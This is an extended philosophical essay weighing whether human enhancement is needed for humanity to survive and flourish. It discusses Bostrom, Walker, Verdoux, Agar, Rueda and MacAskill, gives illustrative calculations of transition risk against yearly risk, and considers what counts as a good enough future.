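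In his 2019 paper, Bostrom also replies that engineers could design a surveillance system that works only with permission from several independent bodies and shows each official only what they need. He adds that a system built carefully in peacetime might keep a frightened government from rushing into a much worse one after an attack. This second reply is persuasive if such an attack is likely, but it could justify almost any expansion of state power, since somebody can always imagine a worse version. The first is more promising, although the system's designers would have to protect its safeguards from future governments with strong reasons to remove them.

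*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique on the website LessWrong, objects to the case for giving states much more power. Part of the dispute is about what Bostrom recommends. He says a general defence against the worst inventions would need constant worldwide surveillance. He counts this as a reason to develop such surveillance, but declines to say whether the reason outweighs the dangers. A government able to watch everyone could also use that power for purposes other than preventing plagues. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian regimes were afraid to report bad news, which made the regimes bad at noticing disasters. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

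This objection has little force against air filters, licences for dangerous laboratories or a treaty with inspectors. It is strongest against Bostrom's most extreme remedy, surveillance to guard against a weapon that almost anyone could make from common materials and that no defence could stop. If such a weapon appeared, people might have to choose between terrible surveillance and terrible destruction. That would make the unenhanced path very unattractive, but humanity could still survive by taking it.

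### What a defender of the necessity claim would have to prove

Each of these routes is difficult, and supporters of enhancement often stop there. But a necessity claim requires all of them to fail. Suppose that there are five independent routes to safety, each with an 80 per cent chance of failing. The chance that all five fail is

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33,

so humanity would have about a two in three chance of surviving by at least one of them. The figures are invented, and real routes are not so independent. Some are also useless alone. If safety required both worldwide policing and a strong world authority, and each had only a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting both would be 4 per cent.

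The defender's best strategy is therefore to find one cause that would make every route fail. One candidate is that voters care too little about strangers and the future, as Persson and Savulescu claim. If they are right, the same voters might refuse to pay for vaccines, reject inspections and elect leaders who break treaties. The Montreal Protocol is evidence against such a general weakness, since people accepted costs to prevent harm that would have fallen largely on later generations. The defender can answer that those costs were low, and that people would behave worse if safety required larger sacrifices.

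She would then have to show that the weakness lies in human nature, and that no combination of laws, incentives, education and machines could make up for it over the period she has in mind. The Soviet anthrax programme shows only that a government will cheat on a treaty that doesn't provide for inspections, and adding them is one obvious response.

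## Whether attempting enhancement is safer than refusing it

One can argue that trying to enhance people is humanity's best bet while granting that treaties and inspections might work. Mark Walker, a philosophy professor, made this case in 2009 in the online magazine The Global Spiral. In a passage reprinted in First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, he admits that creating posthumans "may be a very dangerous social experiment", but he thinks refusing to try is even more dangerous because a future with only humans will very probably end in extinction.

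### Walker's three options

Walker compares carrying on as now, giving up the dangerous technologies, and creating posthumans, by whom he means beings altered so much that they would form a new genus. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Developing this century's technologies for peaceful purposes also gives more and more people the means to end civilisation.
2. If humanity carries on as now, it will therefore probably destroy itself.
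3. Relinquishment would work only if every country destroyed its tools and knowledge, which is not realistic.
4. People misuse technology because they are stupid or vicious.
5. Intelligence and virtue have deep roots in biology, so technology could produce beings who are smarter and more virtuous than we are.
6. These beings would have little more capacity for evil than humans have now or soon will have.
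7. So creating posthumans is the least dangerous option.

Walker supports the third premise with the example of alcohol prohibition in the United States, which failed partly because the knowledge and basic equipment for brewing were everywhere. He thinks the same is now true of genetic engineering. In the passage that Verdoux quotes, he adds that a ban would have to be global, and that very few countries with advanced genetic technology will be keen to give it up without good assurances that all the others will too. These are strong reasons to doubt that a complete ban would work. They are much weaker objections to narrow measures, such as licensing the companies that make DNA to order, because those don't require anyone to destroy knowledge.

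Walker hopes that "the brightest and most virtuous" will lead civilisation through the danger, so his plan requires radical enhancement of only some people, the third of the four steps set out at the beginning. But if the danger is a malicious amateur with a home laboratory, creating posthumans doesn't remove it. A reader commenting on Walker's essay raised this objection, and also asked why the wisest and best people don't run the world today, and why they would be more likely to if technology had made them that way. Walker could answer that posthuman leaders would design better vaccines and wiser laws. That is plausible, but institutions and ordinary technology would then provide the protection, and posthumans would contribute by running them better than people could.

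People still make simpler versions of the argument. *Survival of the Richest*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, calls the combination of "apelike brains" and modern technology lethal and concludes that we should "(probably)" embrace transhumanism.

### Is there a limit to how much harm anyone can do?

Walker's sixth premise supports much of the argument. He reasons that if a human can already destroy civilisation, a posthuman can't do much worse, so creating one adds little danger and might benefit humanity a great deal.

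If destroying civilisation is the worst that can happen, posthumans couldn't cause a worse disaster than humans already can, but they might be more likely to cause one. Suppose that a human terrorist who releases an engineered virus has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation, and a far cleverer terrorist has a 1 in 10 chance. Both have the capacity, but the second is a hundred times more likely to succeed. Posthumans might also have less to fear from their own weapons. A human who releases a plague risks killing himself and his family, while a being with a different immune system, or no body at all, might be safe from it.

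The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, published a short reply to Walker questioning whether there is any such limit. Neuroscience could open up new kinds of pain and degradation, and some transhumanists want to remake the whole of nature, so the end of human civilisation may not be the worst possible outcome. The reply also calls Walker's argument close to a tautology, because if the project produces wiser and better beings, they will of course behave more wisely and better. Whether to attempt the project depends on how often such attempts would go wrong, but the sixth premise only concerns how much damage a failure could do.

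The New Atlantis also asks how humans would recognise posthuman virtue. It gives the example of a cat that is fed less than it wants, for its own good, and probably doesn't see this as kindness. Posthumans might similarly do things for our benefit that we experienced as cruelty. People who built the first posthumans would want to check that they were good before giving them power, but a being much cleverer than its examiners might pass their tests without being good.

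Even successful enhancement might not deliver what Walker promises. If posthumans replaced human civilisation with something radically different, they would not have led it through perilous times, and The New Atlantis suggests that this might be just another way of destroying it. First Things similarly remarks that apparently we can save humanity only by getting rid of it ourselves. One answer is that Bostrom's definition of humanity covers all intelligent life from Earth, so successors who carried on what people care about would count as survival. But many people would still consider that outcome a failure. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* holds that keeping humanity human is the most neglected long-term goal, and one that the average person would certainly share. That claim about public opinion is a guess, but a believable one.

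### The pessimist's version

Verdoux adopts Walker's comparison but little of his optimism. He argues that the transhumanist programme would make humanity more likely to destroy itself, because it speeds up genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, the technologies he considers most dangerous. But he thinks the alternatives would almost certainly increase the risk more, so he calls transhumanism "the safest unsafe passage into the future".

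Verdoux counts kinds of existential risk to show how fast the danger is growing. He finds one or two before 1945, mainly comets and asteroids. Bostrom's 2002 list has 23, including several that people expect in the coming decades. Verdoux concludes that a single century will have multiplied the categories by between 12 and 23. He speculates about an "existential risk singularity", when new dangers would appear so quickly that self-destruction would be virtually guaranteed.

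The count is weak evidence because four of the 23 categories are catch-alls for dangers nobody has foreseen, and splitting nuclear war into three categories would lengthen the list without increasing the danger. Verdoux also cites estimates of the total risk, which are more direct evidence. Bostrom thought the chance of self-annihilation should be put at no less than 25 per cent. The astronomer Martin Rees gave even odds that our present civilisation would survive this century, though civilisation could collapse without everybody dying.

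Verdoux reaches his ranking by eliminating the other options:

- **Giving up whole fields of technology.** He expects this to drive research underground, where amateurs would be more dangerous than professionals in controlled laboratories.
- **Developing technology but banning the alteration of people.** The political theorist Francis Fukuyama defends such a ban because he thinks equal rights depend on a shared human nature. Verdoux replies that secret enhancers would break it and might become superior to everyone else, and that it does nothing to stop people misusing the other technologies.
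- **Going back to hunting and gathering.** The Earth could not feed its present population this way, so the change would cause suffering that he finds morally repugnant.

His third elimination is convincing, but the other two are less so. A ban would leave some amateurs at work, but it would also make equipment harder to buy and slow the discoveries they depend on. Permitting enhancement would not get rid of them either. A hobbyist who can make a virus in his garage could make it just as easily in a world that welcomes posthumans, and probably more easily if that world has spent decades improving the tools. He also leaves out the narrower measures in the previous section, which restrict part of a field without abandoning all of it.

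*Rational Capitulationism* (Torres 2009), a shorter statement of the same view, is openly tentative in endorsing it. It combines "practical optimism" with "theoretical pessimism", meaning that one can work hard to improve humanity's chances while expecting them to stay poor. Torres also concedes that defences might grow as quickly as the dangers. If they did, carrying on as now would be much safer than the elimination argument assumes.

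### War between humans and posthumans

Some critics think enhancement could cause a catastrophe rather than prevent one. In 2002 the legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed an international treaty against human cloning and heritable genetic changes. They feared that posthumans would regard ordinary people as inferior, fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might try to kill the posthumans first. They described species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction.

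This can happen without anyone being especially wicked, as long as each side fears the other and believes it is safer to strike first, as with the missile submarines in Bostrom's example. Ordinary humans would have a particular reason to strike early, because they would be strongest while there were few posthumans.

Bostrom replied in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) that enhancement would probably produce a continuum of people with different modifications rather than two separate camps. He pointed out that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already gang up and enslave the shortest 10 per cent, but they don't. Well-organised societies hold together despite containing many groups that could destroy the rest.

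This is a good reply where enhancement is modest. Tall and short people are born to the same parents, marry each other and are about equally hard to kill, and the same would mostly be true of people with slightly better memories. The reply is less reassuring about the beings Walker wants. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) describes how a continuum could end. If heritable changes accumulated until altered and unaltered people could no longer have children together, they would become separate breeding populations and eventually separate species. Rueda leaves open whether the two would fight, dominate one another, live as equals or benefit from each other's company, but he expects the disruption to be worse if access to the technology is unequal.

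History gives some support to both sides. Groups with much better weapons have often enslaved or killed their neighbours, even though their victims were fully human. But many unequal societies have lived in peace for long periods, and some powerful groups have given up slaves and colonies, partly because they came to think they should.

### Would better beings spare us?

In 2013, the philosopher Nicholas Agar raised a worry that would remain even if posthumans were peaceful and kind. As Rakić and Ćirković summarise his argument, most people already accept that we may feed carrots, which have no moral status, to rabbits, which have some, and that we may harm rhesus monkeys in experiments that help human beings, who have more. If there were *post-persons*, beings whose moral status was as far above ours as ours is above a monkey's, then by the same reasoning it might be permissible to sacrifice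 us for their sake. Agar concludes that we should not create them.

Walker's promise of virtue does not answer this worry. A virtuous post-person might still harm us because it was right, rather than for fun as a vicious one might, much as a conscientious scientist uses monkeys to test a vaccine. If morality permits sacrificing us, beings who always act morally would have no scruples about doing it.

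The pattern is open to doubt. Many people reject the experiments on monkeys. Others hold that status stops rising once a being is a person, someone who can reason about her life and make claims on others. We don't think doctors may sacrifice a person of ordinary intelligence to save a genius, even if the difference between them is large. If personhood is such a threshold, post-persons would have no greater claims than we do, however impressive they were. Agar can reply that humans would naturally like that theory, and that post-persons might reject it. His case for caution needs only a fair chance that they would.

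Other philosophers disagreed about his paper. Robert Sparrow agreed that post-persons were undesirable, and Michael Hauskeller thought them unlikely. Ingmar Persson and Thomas Douglas thought them imaginable and desirable, and Douglas argued that benefits might compensate for or outweigh the harms.

Rakić and Ćirković, who favour voluntary moral enhancement, offer two arguments in reply. Both arguments assume that post-persons are morally better than we are as well as cleverer.

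Their *inductive* argument is that morally enhanced beings would feel a duty not to harm those who created them. Humans already hesitate to wipe out species of lower moral status, so morally better beings would hesitate even more.

The evidence for this is mixed at best. People protect tigers and whales, and many think it would be wrong to exterminate any species of mammal. But people have also driven many species to extinction, usually without meaning to, by taking the land those animals needed. Agar's worry was also about sacrifice, and a species can survive while its members are sacrificed. Chickens are in no danger of extinction because people keep billions of them, but few of us would find a similar future for humans reassuring. Gratitude might restrain the first generation of post-persons, but their distant descendants might feel no more grateful to us than we do to *Homo erectus*.

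The *deductive* argument goes much further:

1. Morally enhanced persons make better moral judgements than mere persons.
2. Post-persons are, by definition, morally enhanced.
3. So post-persons make better moral judgements than mere persons.

Rakić and Ćirković infer that we have a moral duty to accept what post-persons consider preferable, and that even if post-persons decided to obliterate us, their view would be morally superior to our wish to go on existing.

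The three numbered steps are valid, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because a better judge can still be wrong. A doctor makes better diagnoses than her patients, but if she proposes to remove a patient's healthy leg, the patient should still ask for a second opinion. The more drastic and irreversible a decision is, the less sensible it is to defer to someone whose judgment is only better on average.

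The first premise is also doubtful. Rakić and Ćirković define moral enhancement as an improvement in the moral value of someone's actions or character, and they mainly emphasize acting consistently on one's moral beliefs. But a person could become much more consistent and still believe terrible things. An inquisitor who overcame his reluctance to burn heretics, for example, would be acting more consistently on his principles. Rakić and Ćirković could also require post-persons to have true moral beliefs, but then the argument would apply only to beings already known to be right, and nobody has explained how humans could know whether a post-person's moral beliefs were true.

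Their case is stronger when they describe the enhancement they actually recommend, which includes respect for the freedom of others. Beings with that trait would presumably not obliterate people who wished to live. But this makes the deductive argument unnecessary, and safety then depends heavily on which traits the designers choose and whether they succeed in producing them. The deductive argument doesn't help answer the question of safety, because its conclusion is that we would have no right to complain if the catastrophe happened.

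### Losing what matters without a war

Bostrom described a slower danger in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). Enhanced or artificial minds might be able to copy themselves and edit their own motives, so they could evolve far faster than animals. The minds that won this competition would not necessarily have lives worth living. Humour, love, games, music and conversation take time and energy, and if they no longer gave a net competitive advantage, minds that did without them would spread. In the bleakest version, minds hand over one mental function after another to efficient standard modules until nobody conscious is left.

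A small disadvantage in growth would be enough to make minds that value art and friendship a tiny minority. Suppose, with invented figures, that minds which spend some of their resources on these things increase by 4 per cent a year, while minds that only work increase by 5 per cent. If each kind starts as half of the population, the first kind makes up less than 1 per cent of it after 500 years. This requires no violence, and the first kind may be as numerous and happy as ever until resources run short and the two kinds have to compete.

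Bostrom doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. He suggests that a singleton, or single world authority, could change the conditions so that beings with worthwhile lives prospered. But a singleton brings the risk of lasting tyranny that Caplan described, and anyone who relies on one to make enhancement safe has to count that risk too. Only radical enhancement threatens the outcome Bostrom describes, since parents who choose embryos with a slightly lower risk of depression do not create minds that can multiply rapidly. Refusing to enhance human beings would not remove the danger either, because purely artificial minds could set off the same competition.

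### Dying out on purpose

Rueda considers the possibility that people might pursue human extinction as a moral project, which sets enhancement apart from asteroids and nuclear war. He builds the case for it from Savulescu's principle that parents who are going to have a child should choose the one with the best prospects of a good life. Since humanity intends to go on having descendants, it should choose those who will have the best lives. If posthuman lives are better than human ones, those descendants should be posthuman. Rueda calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity.

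A strict utilitarian would add that well-being matters equally whichever species enjoys it. If a posthuman life contained twice as much well-being as a human one, 6 billion posthumans would be better than 10 billion humans. Humanity might then have a duty to stop reproducing and leave the world to posthumans.

Rueda sets out this argument to reject it. Large parts of the population would refuse to take part, so the likely result is a divided world rather than a smooth replacement of humans by posthumans. People alive today, and the animals used in the experiments, would bear heavy burdens for the sake of beings who might never exist, because a war or an asteroid could end the project halfway. We also don't know what posthumans would value. Bostrom himself has said that we can't imagine posthuman capacities any more than a chimpanzee can imagine ours, which makes it hard to plan a paradise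 for them. Rueda adds that posthumans might also be dissatisfied and seek their own extinction in favour of something better still.

The argument also has a gap that Rueda doesn't pursue. A couple choosing between two embryos wrongs nobody, because neither possible child exists yet, but humanity's choice would affect billions of living people, many of whom want human grandchildren. And even if it were good to create posthumans, that wouldn't require humans to disappear unless there was too little room or too few resources for both.

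But even if the argument is unsound, it poses a risk if a powerful enough group believes it. Such people would not see themselves as malicious, and a programme of moral enhancement might even make them more determined if it strengthened their concern for the welfare of future beings.

### How long the gamble takes to pay off

Some of these dangers come from attempting the change and others from living with its results. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes *step risk*, which people face once when they make a transition, from *state risk*, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. A family living below an unstable hillside faces a state risk every winter, and would take a step risk by driving over an icy mountain pass to a new home. Whether the family should move depends on how dangerous the pass is, how much safer the new home is, and how long they expect to live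 there.

Let *q* be the chance that the attempt at enhancement itself ends in catastrophe, *r*₀ the yearly risk if humanity refuses, and *r*₁ the yearly risk after a successful attempt. By the same reasoning about accumulated risk as before, attempting enhancement gives a better chance of surviving *T* years when

(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*₁)^*T* > (1 − *r*₀)^*T*.

The two sides are equal when

*T* = −ln(1 − *q*) / ln[(1 − *r*₁)/(1 − *r*₀)].

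All the inputs here are invented. If *r*₀ is 0.2 per cent a year, *r*₁ is 0.05 per cent and the transition risk is 10 per cent, attempting enhancement becomes safer overall than refusing it after about 70 years. With a transition risk of 30 per cent, that takes about 237 years. If *r*₁ equals *r*₀, attempting enhancement never becomes safer, because humanity has taken the transition risk without lowering the annual risk.

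| Years | Chance of survival if humanity refuses | Attempts, *q* = 10% | Attempts, *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 88% | 68% |
| 100 | 82% | 86% | 67% |
| 300 | 55% | 77% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 55% | 42% |

Someone who cares mainly about her children and grandchildren should therefore be much more cautious than someone who cares about the next thousand years. Refusing enhancement carries an 18 per cent risk over the next century, so for the sake of that century alone, a transition risk above 18 per cent would not be worth taking even if posthumans made the world perfectly safe. Over a thousand years, the original figures would justify a transition risk of up to 78 per cent. Such a high figure should make us suspicious of the assumption that the yearly risks stay constant for so long.

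### Which inputs are in dispute

The value of *r*₀ is the least arbitrary of the three. At 0.2 per cent a year it adds up to about 18 per cent a century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six. Walker thinks the risk is high enough to make extinction probable, but does not say over what period. Those who trust institutions think the risk could fall without enhancement. If better treaties and vaccines reduced *r*₀ from 0.2 to 0.05 per cent after 50 years, enhancement with a transition risk of 10 per cent would never become the safer choice, because its only advantage would come during those 50 years and would be worth about 7 percentage points.

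Walker's argument also requires *r*₁ to be well below *r*₀. If enhancement lowered the yearly risk only from 0.2 to 0.19 per cent, it would take over a thousand years to offset a transition risk of 10 per cent. The New Atlantis questions whether we have any reason to expect such a large reduction, and Bostrom's evolutionary scenario suggests that the risk could keep accumulating long after a successful transition.

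Annas, Andrews and Isasi, and Agar, give reasons to think that *q* is large, while Rakić and Ćirković give reasons to think it is small, at least for morally enhanced beings. None of them gives a numerical estimate. Conflict with posthumans may not even belong in *q*. If the two populations lived side by side indefinitely, the risk of war between them would recur every year and so belong in *r*₁, where it would weaken Walker's case far more.

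People also disagree about whether the formula should count peaceful replacement by posthumans as survival or as another way of losing humanity. Counting it as survival improves Walker's odds. Otherwise, *q* has to include part of what he counts as success.

Verdoux's best point is that refusing enhancement, which the formula treats as free of step risk, may be dangerous too. If a ban fails, someone may attempt enhancement in secret and do it badly. If, for example, there is an even chance of such an attempt, and it carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, then refusal has a step risk of 20 per cent, and an open programme with a risk of 10 per cent is safer from the start. This argument is strong if secret enhancers could produce dangerous posthumans. It is much weaker while nobody knows how to produce them, and it also assumes that an open programme would end the secret ones.

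### Waiting, or changing less

People could also delay enhancement instead of attempting it now or refusing it for ever. If research could reduce the transition risk from 30 to 10 per cent in 20 years, waiting would raise the chance of surviving a thousand years from 42 to 53 per cent. With these figures, it would be worth waiting up to 167 years for the same improvement. Waiting is riskier if *r*₀ is higher or rising, and it is pointless if nobody uses the time to make the attempt safer. But someone can accept Walker's ranking and still want a long delay, which would also allow time for the patient reflection that Ord recommends.

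Enhancement also takes time to have any effect. If the safer period began only when the first enhanced children had grown up, say after 30 years, the break-even point would move from 70 years to 100.

Walker compares doing nothing with creating a new genus, and leaves out the options in between. Suppose that modest enhancement within the present human range carried a transition risk of only 1 per cent, because it gave nobody decisive power over others, and lowered the yearly risk from 0.2 to 0.18 per cent. The lower yearly risk would make up for the transition risk after about 50 years, sooner than under the radical programme with its 10 per cent risk. Modest enhancement would remain the better choice until about year 73, after which the radical programme would be better. But people who had started modestly could look at the results before deciding whether to go further, as long as the first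 changes were reversible. Rueda admits that moderate heritable changes could still add up, over a very long time, to a different species without anyone having decided to create one, and he leaves this difficulty for others to solve.

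## Whether a good enough future requires changing human beings

Even if people deal with the dangers discussed so far, with or without enhancement, humanity could survive for a million years in misery. How much people would still have to change depends on how good the future has to be. The answer differs for four increasingly ambitious targets: a decent life for everyone, freedom from most severe suffering, no one forced to die of ageing, and a substantial share of all the value the future could hold.

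### A decent life for everyone

We take a decent life to include enough food, a safe home, schooling, basic medicine, protection from violence and a say in government. People in countries such as Denmark and Japan have already secured most of this for nearly everybody without enhancing their bodies or brains. Doing the same worldwide is much harder, but nothing in human biology seems to rule it out.

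*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) calls the growth of civilisation humanity's most glorious achievement because it freed much of the world from illiteracy, periodic starvation and life expectancies of twenty years. Progress has continued since. By United Nations estimates, the share of children who died before the age of five fell from about one in eleven in 1990 to about one in 27 in 2023. Bostrom thinks there are limits to what education, self-examination and social reform can achieve, but he is referring to posthuman ways of living that he wants people to explore, which aren't needed to feed and school every child.

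Wealth alone won't be enough. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out that slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments came from prevailing moral beliefs, not from a shortage of resources. Persson and Savulescu would add that voters in rich countries still care too little about strangers. That could slow progress, but this target doesn't require people to be very generous. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, they will be about seven times higher in a century, and a small share of them would pay for a great deal of food and medicine.

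The target is further away if "everyone" includes animals. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals each year may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being. People could also end that suffering without altering themselves, by changing how they farm or what they eat.

### Freedom from most severe suffering

The transhumanist David Pearce thinks ordinary means can't end suffering. In a talk published as HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), he argues roughly as follows:

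1. Each person's mood moves around a set-point, which is partly inherited.
2. Good and bad events usually shift it only for a while.
3. Unpleasant feelings helped our ancestors' genes to spread, so normal brains will go on producing them.
4. So no improvement in people's surroundings can abolish suffering.
5. Changing the brain or the genes could.

Pearce supports the second step with studies suggesting that people paralysed in an accident are typically no unhappier six months later than they were before it. But a later study, by the psychologist Richard Lucas in 2007, followed large groups in Germany and Britain for years and found that people who became severely disabled reported a lasting fall in life satisfaction. Circumstances also seem to matter a great deal across countries. In recent editions of the World Happiness Report, people in Finland rate their lives at nearly 8 out of 10 on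 average, and people in Afghanistan below 2.

Surroundings can have a large effect even on traits that are strongly heritable. Height is one such trait, yet average height rose by more than ten centimetres in many countries over the past century or so as diets and health improved.

Even if Pearce is right that ending all suffering requires changing human beings, the target here is only to end most of the severe suffering. Much of that comes from war, torture, hunger, untreated pain and serious mental illness. Peace, better policing, food and morphine would prevent or relieve a lot of it. Treating depression would also help, and it doesn't count as enhancement because it is therapy.

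Some severe suffering would remain. If one person in a thousand suffered terribly in a population of 10 billion, that would be 10 million people. Such a world might meet the target, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for agony would not call it good enough.

Pearce discusses three technical remedies: electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, better drugs, and genetic change. He sets electrodes aside, at least for now, because people in constant uniform bliss would stop responding to their surroundings and wouldn't want to raise children. He wants everyone to have a temperament like that of the few people psychiatrists call *hyperthymic*, or a much happier one. Hyperthymic people are nearly always very happy, but their happiness still varies, and they respond sensibly to what happens around them.

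Giving everybody the temperament a few people already have would be a modest enhancement, because it stays within the present human range. Pearce says most preferences could stay the same, so someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven would still prefer Mozart but enjoy both more. Raising mood far above anything people now experience would be a radical enhancement.

Even the modest version carries risks. In 2019 doctors described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with rare genetic variants who feels almost no pain or anxiety. She sometimes notices a burn only when she smells her skin burning. Pearce's plan depends on keeping the warning of injury while removing the distress, and nobody has shown how to do that for a whole population.

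### No one forced to die of ageing

Ordinary medicine is much less likely to reach this target. Bostrom says curing all heart disease and cancer would raise life expectancy by only six or seven years. People saved from one disease of old age soon die of another, so only slowing or stopping ageing itself would make a large difference.

In Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, a dragon eats trainloads of people every day, and for centuries people accept this as a fact of life. When engineers finally kill it with a missile, the king is horrified that they didn't start sooner. Bostrom thinks we have the same reasons to end ageing, which he says kills about 70 people a minute, or about 37 million a year. He wants to extend healthy life, since extra years of frailty would be pointless.

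Whether halting ageing would count as enhancement depends on whether ageing is a disease. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) notes that some biologists now regard it as one, which would make halting it therapy. He follows most writers in calling it enhancement, because people would live much longer than anyone ever has. If people stopped ageing and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in any given year from accidents, infections or violence, they would live for another thousand years on average. That is well above the 500-year life expectancy that Bostrom counts as a posthuman condition, although their intelligence and motives could stay the same.

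The fable makes the case look simpler than it is, because killing the dragon brings no loss comparable to the lives it saves. Ending ageing would mean that fewer people ever exist, and that new generations replace old rulers and ideas far more slowly. A stable population of 10 billion has about 125 million births a year if people live to 80, but only 10 million if they live to 1,000. Bostrom accepts that overpopulation could become a problem, and suggests that people might have children later and less often, use resources more efficiently, or settle space.

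Someone could therefore reasonably leave this target out of a good enough future. If it belongs there, people need at least one radical enhancement, which would have to be optional and available to everyone.

### A substantial share of all possible value

The last target compares the future with the best it could have been. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives three estimates of how much life the future could contain. If the Earth supports a billion people for a billion years, there will be about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. If biological humans settle the reachable universe, they could have at least 10^34 years of life, or about 10^32 lives of that length. If minds run on computers, the figure rises to at least 10^52 lives.

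The number of lives on Earth is

10^16 / 10^52 = 10^−36

of the largest number. What share of the *value* this represents depends on how value grows with the number of lives. The table assumes that all the lives are equally good and compares three possible rules. In the second, every tenfold increase in lives adds the same amount of value. In the third, value levels off, reaching half of its maximum at 10^12 lives.

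| Future | Lives | Value grows in proportion | Each tenfold increase adds the same | Value levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10^16 | 10^−36 | 31% | 99.99% |
| Biological humans across space | 10^32 | 10^−20 | 62% | almost 100% |
| Minds on computers | 10^52 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If value grows in proportion to the number of lives, a billion happy years on Earth are worth almost nothing compared with what was possible, and settling space with ordinary bodies hardly helps. If value levels off early enough, people who never leave Earth can achieve nearly all the possible value. Staying on Earth could also be enough if a good enough future requires only a fixed number of good lives. If that number is a trillion, humanity would exceed it ten thousand times over in a billion years on Earth.

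Even the first rule doesn't require anyone alive to change. Engineers could fill distant galaxies with artificial minds while unaltered humans kept the Earth, which would reduce the total by almost nothing. Meeting this target would then require creating posthumans, but not enhancing human beings.

It would also require those minds to be conscious. Erik Hoel, the neuroscientist who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, argues that machines could behave very intelligently and experience nothing. In that case the 10^52 lives would have no value for anyone living them, and biological humans in space would be the best of the three futures. Bostrom responds to doubts about his estimate by arguing that even a 1 per cent chance that it is correct leaves an enormous expected value. His argument works only if value keeps growing in proportion to the number of lives, and the size of the resulting figure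 is a good reason to wonder whether it does.

### Near-best and good enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views make a near-best future very hard to reach. They measure value on a scale from extinction, which counts as zero, to a *best feasible future*, one better than 99.99 per cent of the ways things could go. A *near-best* future, which they also call a *eutopia*, has at least 90 per cent of that best future's value, and a *mostly-great* future has at least half.

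They measure how good a future is by comparing gambles. For example, a eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a 50-50 gamble between eutopia and extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a future they call *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little. They think this future could miss most of the value available, in ways its inhabitants might never notice, even though most people would surely call it good enough. It might be too small, deny rights to digital minds, or grant them so much power that human values disappear. Its people could also be mistaken about what makes a life go well, for instance by pursuing pleasure when knowledge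 and friendship matter more.

They suggest showing how one mistake can do so much damage by treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.81 but a value of 0.05. If five factors vary independently and every score is equally likely, the average future is worth about 0.03, while a future better than 99.9 per cent of the others is worth about 0.48. If we take 0.48 as the best feasible value, about one future in 65 is mostly great.

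*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, objects that the model multiplies only positive numbers, so it can't represent futures that could be worse than extinction. This is correct, but allowing negative values would make the average future look worse, so the objection doesn't support the view that a near-best future is easy to achieve.

The model is only an illustration, but Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a more general argument. If value grows in proportion to resources, a wonderful civilisation confined to the Milky Way achieves only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. This may hold even if value has an upper limit. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe already contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value still grows almost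 in proportion to its size.

A limit on the value of humanity's own contribution makes the target easier to reach, but then it matters how we combine good and bad. If each has its own limit, a huge civilisation could reach the limit for good things and still contain enough suffering, in a tiny fraction of its territory, to cancel most of that value. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this. But then, if a million galaxies of happiness exactly balance a million galaxies of misery, adding one happy solar system could move the total from no better than extinction to nearly ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that hard to believe.

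Even if their conclusion about near-best futures is true, a good enough future could still be fairly easy to reach, because a small share of a huge amount can be plenty. A teacher who earns $100,000 isn't poor, though that is a millionth of a $100 billion fortune. A participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* similarly says that a future worth 10^−5 of the best feasible one need not be barren or hollow.

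The two standards can also lead to opposite choices. On the view that value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who wants a good enough future would choose the guaranteed utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that choosing the gamble can look fanatical, and MacAskill doesn't recommend aiming straight for one picture of perfection. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, he favours *viatopia*, a temporary state of society from which people could steer towards a near-best future.

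None of this shows that people need altered brains. Enhancement might help them discover what matters, but they could also choose the wrong enhancement.

### Whether we may settle for less

Aiming for a good enough future is a form of satisficing. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, and satisficing consequentialists say that an outcome only has to be good enough. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) argues that every version of this view he considers is unacceptable because it lets people act in order to prevent a better outcome.

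Suppose any future worth at least 50 is good enough, and the world is heading for one worth 80. An official could press a button that lowers this to 60 and benefits nobody. The rule permits her to press it because 60 is above the threshold, even though she would be making the future worse for no reason. Some satisficers try to avoid this result by considering how much an agent would have to sacrifice to do better. Bradley argues that these attempts also fail, and he challenges satisficers to find a version that solves a real problem without permitting what he calls the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

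One reply is that satisficing should only allow people to do less than the best when doing the best would require too much sacrifice from them. The official gives up nothing by leaving the button alone, so she has no excuse for pressing it. A critic can answer that a rule strict enough to forbid every needless loss will require nearly as much sacrifice as a rule that requires the best. But the amount of sacrifice does seem to matter. Refusing a dangerous treatment is easier to justify than pressing the button, even if both prevent the same amount of good.

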